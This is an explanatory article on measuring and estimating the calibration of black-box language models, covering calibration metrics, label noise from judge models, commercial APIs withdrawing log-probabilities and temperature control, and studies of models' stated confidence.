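# Calibration of black-box language models: estimating confidence from text alone, and what it costs

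## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to a set of predictions matches how often those predictions come true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to anything that attaches probabilities to its predictions, including a large language model.

Language models produce wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones. An estimate of the probability that each answer is right would help users decide which answers to check and which to accept. This probability is harder to estimate with black-box access, where users can only send text to a model and receive text back, as with many of the strongest models. Researchers have tried asking the model being assessed, called the target model, for the probability, sampling it several times and comparing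 the answers, and training a second model to predict its mistakes. Comparing these methods requires a definition of a good confidence estimate and a way to measure how far a given estimate falls short.

### A property of many answers

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, defined perfect calibration in the form that work on language models still uses:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

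If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right. A single answer can't confirm or refute this, because a confidence of 0.8 is compatible with the answer being right or wrong. Testing it requires collecting many such answers, say a hundred, and checking whether about 80 of them are right. The result also depends on which questions are asked, so calibration is a property of a model together with a question set. A model that is well calibrated on trivia may be poorly calibrated on tax law.

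In practice few answers share exactly the same confidence, so analysts sort them into bins, for instance ten bins of width 0.1, and compare confidence with accuracy inside each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the fraction of answers in the bin that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the bin's mean confidence. The best possible value is zero.

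The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecaster minimises her expected Brier score by reporting the probability she actually believes, so she gains nothing by shading it.

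AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and gets three right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second, so ECE is 0.15. The squared error at 0.9 is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, and at 0.6 it is 0.16 and 0.36. The squared errors for all ten answers add up to 2.85, so the Brier score is 0.285. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher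 confidence in six pairs and the lower in another six, and the other twelve are ties, so AUROC is 0.5.

If all ten answers instead get a confidence of 0.6, ECE drops to 0, because 60% of them are right. AUROC stays at 0.5, because identical confidences don't help in choosing which answers to check. Confidences can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly but be badly calibrated, for example if each of the six right answers gets 0.99 and each of the four wrong ones gets 0.98.

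| Confidences for the ten answers | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 for the right ones, 0.98 for the wrong ones | 0.386 | 0.384 | 1 |

The Brier score combines calibration and ranking. In the top row, miscalibration accounts for 0.045 of the 0.285. The other 0.24 is the score a method would get by giving every answer 60% confidence, which is the overall accuracy, and using two confidence levels did not reduce it. An evaluation has to report both calibration and ranking, because a Brier score alone does not show which one is poor, and ECE and AUROC cannot replace each other.

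ECE also depends on the number of bins, which is an arbitrary choice. This choice matters more for language models than for most classifiers because language models' stated confidences cluster on a few round values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and found that ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between ten and twenty bins. Most of the model's confidences were values such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved many answers into a different bin.

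Small samples inflate the estimate of calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 0.6 confidence, the chance that exactly six are right is only about 25%, and any other number counts as calibration error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a version of the measure that squares the gaps, that this bias becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of answers. It cites an earlier proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the sample size, which would give roughly ten bins for a thousand answers. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when a model is nearly always right, giving every answer the same high confidence produces a deceptively low ECE.

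### Scores, confidences and recalibration

Many methods for language models produce an uncertainty score, a number meant to rise with the risk of error, rather than a confidence. The usual example is entropy, which measures how widely a set of outcomes is spread. Entropy is not a probability and can easily be greater than 1, such as 2.1. AUROC works for such scores because it uses only their order, but ECE and the Brier score require probabilities.

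Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) argue in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* that confidence is more useful than an uncertainty score. Either can be used to decide when a model should abstain, but confidence can also be used to calculate costs. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a human check, it makes sense to check every answer whose confidence is below 0.9. An uncertainty score cannot be used this way until someone has worked out what its values mean.

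Recalibration fits a simple function to the confidences of labelled answers and applies it to new ones. Temperature scaling, for example, takes the log-odds of each confidence, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, divides them by a single number $T$ and converts the result back into a probability. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The analyst chooses the $T$ that makes the labelled outcomes most probable or, in some versions, the $T$ with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE).

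Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $\sigma(az + b)$, where $z$ is the score and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score does not have to be a probability, so Platt scaling can turn an entropy into a confidence.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers, and Platt scaling at most reverses it, so neither can fix a score that ranks answers badly. They can still have a large effect on calibration. Mbacke and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 how likely its own answers were to be right. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of these confidences from 0.322 to 0.016 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, but only from 0.325 to 0.183 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. This may be because temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, which cannot move a confidence across 0.5. If a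 model states 0.9 and is right a third of the time, temperature scaling cannot lower its confidence enough to match its accuracy. Platt scaling also adds a shift $b$, so it does not have this limit.

### What token probabilities measure

A language model does compute probabilities of its own, and it may seem odd not to use them. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

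$$P(\text{next token} = k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Users can often set a temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax; higher values make sampled answers more varied. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that this is the same operation as temperature scaling. Analysts fit the temperature to labelled data for recalibration, while people mostly set it by hand for text generation.

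The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{question},\ \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

For a classifier that chooses among a fixed set of labels, the probability of the chosen label is a natural first estimate of confidence. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that this does not work for free text, because there is no fixed list of possible answers and the model produces a new distribution at every step instead of one distribution over answers.

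A deeper problem is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, would write "Canberra" with probability 0.35, "It's Canberra" with 0.25, "The capital is Canberra" with 0.2 and "Sydney" with 0.2. The most probable string has probability 0.35, yet the model names Canberra 80% of the time. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) pointed out, for multiple-choice questions, that the probability of a string is not the probability of the idea it expresses. Longer wordings are also penalized, because each additional token multiplies the string's probability by a number below 1. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes most of this penalty, but the result is no longer the probability of the answer, let alone the probability that the answer is true.

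Semantic entropy approximates adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings by grouping sampled answers by meaning. The 0.8 in the example is the chance that the model will *say* Canberra. Whether it is also the chance that Canberra is right depends on calibration at the level of meaning, which has to be measured. Mattei and Loureiro cite evidence that models are fairly well calibrated in this sense after their initial training on text, but lose some of that calibration through later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning.

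How much of this machinery an outsider can see depends on their level of access. A researcher who has the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can read its internal activity and train detectors on it. An interface that returns token probabilities, usually as logarithms, still lets a user calculate sequence probabilities and token-level entropies. Some authors call this grey-box access, though *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) classifies it as white-box. These scores require almost no extra computation, because they come from a single answer the model has already produced. But many commercial interfaces already did not return token probabilities when that paper appeared, and providers restricted them further in 2025 and 2026. A user with text alone can ask the question again, rephrase it, or have another model assess the answer.

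### Deciding which answers are right

Every measure above requires the labels $y_i$, which are trivial to obtain on a multiple-choice test. For free text, a dataset supplies a reference answer, and a person or an automated grader has to decide whether the model's answer matches it.

Counting the words an answer shares with the reference takes the least computation. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), and its F1 version takes the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29, so a threshold of 0.5 marks it wrong. If the reference is the full sentence, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.83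 and is marked correct. Other rules compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text, and they also need a threshold.

A judge model is a language model that compares an answer with the reference. In the careful version described in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), the judge receives the question, the answer and the reference, and decides only whether the answer matches the reference. It does not assess the answer's correctness independently of the reference. The paper also trains a predictor on labels produced this way, so it uses one judge for the training data and a different one for the test data.

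Human labellers are the most trusted but the least used. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published from 2020 to early 2026 in the main archive of computational linguistics. Of these, 61 (91%) used an automatic rule or model to label correctness, and only 14 of those 61 checked the rule or model against human judgements.

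Mistakes in the labels do not simply average out. Let $a$ be the chance that the labeller marks a wrong answer as right, and $b$ the chance that it marks a right answer as right. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, start from the relation

$$\text{observed accuracy} = a + (b - a) \times \text{true accuracy}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$, a group of answers that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 82% of the time, and a group that is right 20% of the time appears to be right 26% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model then looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. A lenient labeller can also hide a real fault. In the ten-answer example, the group at 0.9 was right 60% of the time. A judge that passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones would be expected to mark 80% of that group right,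 which shrinks the gap from 0.3 to 0.1. Adding more answers only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise, and a majority vote among several labellers does not remove the bias in general. Hanada and Futami had medical annotation and crowdsourcing in mind, but the algebra is the same for a judge model.

For AUROC, much depends on whether the mistakes are random. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, consider labels that flip with probability $q$ regardless of the answer, and derive

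$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \mathrm{AUROC} \times (1 - 2q) + q$$

which is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. With one label in ten flipped, a true AUROC of 0.8 shows up as 0.74. Every method moves toward 0.5, but their order survives. The order is no longer safe when the labeller's mistakes depend on something that also drives the uncertainty score.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that answer length is such a factor. They ran eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets and four models of about seven billion parameters, varying only the labelling rule. The ranking of the methods changed across the seven rules they tried. Two baselines that used only the answer's length, in tokens or in characters, were competitive with more sophisticated methods under word-overlap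 and embedding rules but came last when judge models did the labelling.

Because of the arithmetic already described, a long answer has a low sequence probability and so looks uncertain. It also has a low ROUGE-L F1 and so gets the label "wrong". The score and the label then agree because both depend on length, whether or not the answer is true, and this raises AUROC. To test which labels were reliable, Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers. Judge models agreed most closely with the raters, while several of the older rules depended heavily on the threshold, which published evaluations had set anywhere from 0.1 to 1. The target models were small and the answers were one sentence long, so the size of the distortion may differ in other settings, but the mechanism does not depend on model size.

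Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend judge models, as long as their judgments are first checked against human ones on the task at hand. They add that if the same model is both the judge and part of the uncertainty method, the judge and the method may make the same errors, which would make the method look better than it is.

Later results suggest that agreement with people is necessary but not enough. Ilia and Aziz collected human labels for 100 answers from each of twelve pairings of model and dataset, and used them to rank seven uncertainty methods. When they replaced the human labels with automatic ones, the best methods tended to lose the most AUROC. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the best method was asking the model to state its confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92. It lost 0.11 on average under the better automatic labellers and 0.22 under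 middling ones, which dropped it to around fourth place. Some of the weakest methods gained. The formula for random flips predicts part of this, since a method near 0.5 has little to lose. But labellers with nearly equal accuracy also produced different rankings, so it matters which answers they get wrong. With only 100 answers per pairing, the individual figures are rough.

This leaves room for abuse as well as error. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the labelling rule most favourable to each method. Perplexity, a simple score based on the average log-probability per token, ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases under their reference labels and in 44% under the rule that favoured it most. They propose computing AUROC separately under several judges and prompts and taking the mean. Using four judges roughly halves the spread of the estimate. Averaging reduces the effect of any one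 judge's quirks but does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

A sample of human labels allows a more direct correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use one to account for a judge's two error rates, correct the measured accuracy, and widen the confidence interval to reflect the uncertainty in both the human-labelled sample and the test sample. Hanada and Futami correct ECE similarly, by inverting their formula. When no true labels exist, they estimate $a$ and $b$ from the pattern of agreement among several labellers, assuming that the labellers err independently, which may well be false for judge models trained on much the same text. The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same at every level of confidence, which length bias violates. Checking this assumption takes human labels from the evaluation itself,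 but perhaps not many, since a relatively small number was enough to tell good judges from bad ones in the settings Ilia and Aziz tested.

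## What commercial APIs no longer return

Developers reach commercial models through an application programming interface (API), and the provider decides which settings a request may contain and what the API returns besides the text. Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all removed options that uncertainty methods relied on.

### OpenAI

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its API returned no token probabilities for the model, although it had done so for the earlier GPT-3 models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company added the parameters logprobs and top_logprobs to its chat API on 15 December 2023. The first returns the log-probability of each token in the answer, and the second adds the most probable alternatives at each position.

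In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, a type that produces a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used log-probabilities as a confidence signal says they lost them when they moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Another developer replied that no reasoning model had offered them since o1-preview. The API's error message reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". These models also have a fixed temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano and got an error that the model supports only the default value of 1.

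As an exception, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 a reasoning setting called "none" in November 2025, which makes the model answer directly. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI documented that temperature, log-probabilities and top_p work only with this setting. (Top_p limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach a given probability.) Developers' tests in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* mostly agree with the documentation. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives per position worked only on GPT-5.1 and caused server errors on the other two. Another developer later got twenty alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. These were internal server errors rather than refusals, so they look more like bugs than policy. While the errors persist, a user can calculate the probability of an answer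 but not the entropy at each step, which requires the alternatives.

The same rule holds for the GPT-6 family. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and the log-probability parameters unless reasoning is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but the most capable models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not. Switching reasoning off also changes how a model arrives at its answers and probably how often they are right, so calibration measured that way may not carry over to the same model with reasoning on.

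### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic appears never to have offered token probabilities for its Claude models, but it did let users set the temperature before Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to 16 April 2026. That model returns an error for any non-default value of temperature, top_p or top_k, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026). Some older models apparently still accept other values, since Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* mentions non-default temperatures on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, among others. Anthropic scheduled one of these models, Sonnet 4.5, for retirement on 30 November 2026.

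OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, drops the three settings for Opus 4.7 without warning, so the request succeeds instead of returning an error. A researcher who samples Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter at "temperature 0.3" and again at "temperature 1" would be running the same experiment twice.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top_p and top_k for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. The guide's list of the model's baseline settings contains no option for token probabilities. Reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, is always on, and a request to disable it returns an error. The same three settings can also cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

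Google added log-probabilities to Gemini and later withdrew them. Developers working with earlier Gemini models had run into "not supported" errors, and one describes hitting a daily limit after three calls in *Get logprobs at output token level*. In July 2025 Google officially introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box". In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that log-probabilities for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, both still in preview, stopped working from one day to the next. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked whether this was a bug. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said that the 3.x models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

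Some models later stopped letting users control temperature as well. According to Vincent Schmalbach's blog summary of Google's migration guide, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the smaller 3.5 Flash-Lite accept temperature and two other settings but ignore them, and future generations will return an error. The change is recent enough that the sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still sets a temperature of 0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

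### The position in December 2026

| Model | Token probabilities | Temperature control | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No | Summaries (documented for GPT-5) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off | Yes | Yes | None to show |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No | Summaries on request (documented for Fable 5) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Accepted but ignored | Summaries (introduced with Gemini 2.5) |

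The limits of two of the newest models are less certain. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide has no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra, which probably has the same limits as GPT-6 Astra. Google's statements concern the 3.x models. If Google kept to its plan, Gemini 4 returns an error when a request sets the temperature, but it is unclear whether the model returns log-probabilities.

The last column needs some explanation. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, says in its documentation that the API does not return reasoning tokens. Users can ask for a summary, but they will not get one for every request. They also receive a count of the reasoning tokens, which shows how long the model reasoned. On Claude Opus 5.5, the reasoning field is empty by default, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

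### Why providers removed them

Providers' stated reasons are mostly about convenience. AI Beat (2026) reports that Anthropic considered temperature and related settings a poor way to control a model's output, found prompting more reliable, and pointed out that a temperature of 0 had never guaranteed identical outputs. LossFunctionary asked in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* why a newer Google interface left out log-probabilities, and was told that Google had streamlined the interface. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide lists the unsupported parameters without giving a reason. When OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview in 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to keep the option of monitoring unedited reasoning.

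Anthropic's argument makes sense for someone who adjusts the temperature to get livelier or more predictable prose, but not for someone who uses temperature to measure uncertainty, because an instruction such as "vary your answers" changes the model's distribution by an unknown amount. Schmalbach similarly notes that Google recommends explicit instructions but does not claim that they reproduce the effect of the old settings.

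Researchers have inferred that providers also withhold probabilities to make models harder to copy. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that the probabilities a commercial API exposes can help an outsider reconstruct part of the model. Providers' restrictions on reasoning text fit this motive. Claude Opus 5.5 may decline requests to reproduce its internal reasoning, under a category named "reasoning extraction", and Microsoft warns that attempts to extract raw reasoning may breach its acceptable use policy. Neither rule mentions log-probabilities, so the motive for withholding them remains an inference.

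### What each restriction prevents

Without token probabilities, a user cannot calculate the likelihood of an answer or any score built on it, such as perplexity. Repeated sampling can replace the calculation, but much less precisely. If a string has probability $p$, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the earlier example, the model wrote the bare string "Canberra" with probability 0.35. Log-probabilities would give this number from a single response. Ten samples estimate it with a standard error of 0.15, and reducing that to 0.01 takes about 2,300 samples. Sampling is impractical for estimating the probability of longer strings. A sentence of thirty tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 0.0012, so that exact wording would appear roughly once in 800 samples. Methods that work from text alone therefore have to group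 answers by meaning, because the same meaning recurs often enough to count.

The loss of temperature control affects the sampling itself. Changing the temperature from 1 to $T$ turns a token's probability $p_k$ into

$$\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model answers with a single token, "Canberra" with probability 0.8 and "Sydney" with 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "Sydney" falls to 0.06, and at 2 it rises to 0.33. The chance that ten samples never include "Sydney" is about 55% at a temperature of 0.5, 11% at 1 and 2% at 2. A user who controls the temperature can bring out rare alternatives without paying for more samples. They would still have to find the temperature at which agreement among the samples matches accuracy, and they cannot search for it if the API fixes the temperature.

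A fixed temperature also rules out a common experimental design, in which researchers take the model's main answer at a temperature near 0 and compare it with samples drawn at a higher temperature. When every response comes from the same setting, the main answer is itself a random draw, and a second request may well return a different one. EvoLink, a company that sells access to models, notes that the Gemini 3.x models no longer support the parameter for returning several answers to one request, so researchers have to send a separate request for each sample.

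Hidden reasoning creates a problem that restoring log-probabilities for the visible text would not solve. A reasoning model first generates a chain of reasoning $r$ and then an answer that depends on it, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains the model might have generated:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, r)$$

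The token probabilities of the final answer give only the last factor, which is the probability of the answer given the one chain of reasoning that the model produced. Suppose that the reasoning settles on Canberra in eight runs out of ten and on Sydney in the other two, and that the model then writes down that city with probability 0.99. The visible answer would have a probability of 0.99 every time, including the two times it is wrong. The variation between cities arises earlier, in text that the user cannot see. Running the model repeatedly reveals it, but the user pays for the hidden reasoning in every run.

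A calibration measurement also goes out of date when the provider changes the model. To address this, OpenAI offers snapshots, which are fixed versions that users can request by name. OpenAI warned in its 2025 API reference that behaviour may change from one snapshot to the next, and the snapshots' names contained dates, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The only snapshot listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has no date, so a user has to trust that the name will keep referring to the same version. Other names are designed to refer to different versions over time. OpenAI released or updated the model behind "chat-latest" four times between May and August 2026, and it recommends a different model for production use. Even a model with a fixed name can change. In March 2026 OpenAI repaired the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images and told users that some results might improve.

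Changes in default settings have a similar effect. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high reasoning effort, and Opus 5.5 to medium. Anyone who switches between them without setting the effort changes both the model and the amount of reasoning, and cannot tell which of them shifted the calibration.

Detecting a shift in calibration after a model update takes new labels. Suppose the accuracy of answers given with 80% confidence falls from 80% to 70%. With 100 labelled answers at that confidence from before the update and 100 from after, the expected difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 400 from each period, it is about 3.3 standard errors.

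## Asking the model to state its confidence

The cheapest way to estimate confidence from text alone is to ask the target model for a number. A prompt might read:

> Answer the question below. Then, on a new line, give the probability, from 0% to 100%, that your answer is correct.
>
> Question: What is the capital of Australia?

If the model returns "Canberra" and "95%", its stated confidence is 0.95. The user pays for one response and a few extra tokens.

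Users can also send the question and answer in a second call and ask how likely the answer is to be right. This costs more because the model has to process both again, but it works for answers that already exist. Alternatively, users can ask for several guesses with a probability for each, or for a verbal grade such as "almost certain" or "likely", which they then convert into a number.

Stated confidence differs from P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. P(True) also shows the model its own answer, but asks only whether the answer is true or false. In the original form, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes, the analyst reads the probability that the model assigns to the token "True". Most of the newest commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so this method can't be used with them. A stated confidence is ordinary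 text. The model writes "95%" because those tokens are likely to come next, and the number may not match any probability inside the model.

There is evidence that a model's stated confidence often does not match its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it examined carry well-calibrated information about their own accuracy along one direction in their internal activity, while their stated confidence lies along another, almost perpendicular direction (cosine similarity below 0.04). A model whose stated confidence is poor may therefore still have the information, but an outsider can't read it from the text.

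### Early results

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues make the best-known case for simply asking the model how confident it is. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. They compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it assigns to its own answer. Many of these models did not return token probabilities, so they estimated that probability by sampling ten answers, merging equivalent ones and taking the share of the most common one. The table gives the ECE for GPT-4.

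| Source of GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated number, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated number, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Verbal grade, converted using a survey of people | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Verbal grade, converted using measured accuracy | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

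Stated confidence cut the error by roughly half or more on all three datasets with four guesses, but only on TriviaQA with one. The advantage was less consistent for Llama 2, and Claude 1's single-guess confidences were slightly worse than its sampled shares on two of the three datasets.

This is partly because the baseline was weak. These models had all been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. This concentrates a model's probability on the preferred answer, so repeated samples agree more often than they should. Asking for several guesses probably helps because it makes the model consider alternatives, which also reduces overconfidence in people. The best row in the table for SciQ and TruthfulQA required labelled answers as well as asking the model, because the researchers recalibrated each phrase by assigning it the accuracy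 they had measured for it on other questions.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) were more pessimistic in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 13B on eight datasets covering arithmetic, counting, dates, common sense, law and ethics. Most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether or not the answer was right. With the basic prompt, ECE averaged 0.52 for GPT-3, 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for GPT-4. AUROC averaged 0.51, 0.55 and 0.63 respectively, so even GPT-4 was not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

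The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence beats another estimate, and an error can halve but still be large, like GPT-4's 0.198 on TruthfulQA. Their questions also tested recall of facts, whereas many of Xiong and colleagues' questions required reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.66 with the basic prompt. At confidences of 80% or more, that means it solved at most about a third of the problems.

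Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate the way people talk about confidence, since people also favour high, round numbers. Larger models did better in their tests, but many small ones still use only a narrow part of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat-style models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

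### Frontier models on public tests

The results in this part all come from outsiders, not from the companies that built the models. The longest series of measurements uses Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. As *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes, the prompt asks for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The evaluators then compute a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

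$$\mathrm{RMS\ error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

This is ECE with squared gaps, so large gaps count for more. With the same bins it is never smaller than ECE.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| OpenAI o3 | 20.3% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
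| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |

The last three rows come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard as of November 2026. The lowest calibration error on the leaderboard was 20%, for a model that answered 46.5% of questions correctly, and the highest was 89%. When the benchmark came out, typical calibration errors were above 80%.

Calibration error can fall because a model answers more questions correctly, even if it gets no better at telling which of its answers are right. A model that states 95% confidence for every question has an error of 85 points if it gets 10% right, and of 15 points if it gets 80% right. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, so a model of that strength could score fairly well on calibration without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

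The figure for o3 has a different problem. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that o3's confidences were spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, while o1's were nearly always high. When they kept o3's answers but replaced its confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100, the error was 36%, about the same as o3's own 34%. If a model gets most questions wrong, stating lower confidences reduces the error, even if the model doesn't give the lower numbers to the answers that are wrong.

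HLE also makes models look more overconfident than they would on an ordinary exam, because a question could enter the benchmark only if several leading models of the time failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence and gets 70 right. If the organisers keep only the 30 it got wrong, its confidence on those is still 70% but its accuracy is zero. The bias is weaker for later models, which were not used in the filtering, but some remains if they tend to fail on the same questions.

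Wrong reference answers also add to the measured calibration error, because some confident answers marked wrong are correct. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected many of these reference answers, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 40% to 48% and lowered its calibration error from 56% to 49%. On the corrected questions alone, the calibration error fell from 74% to 45%.

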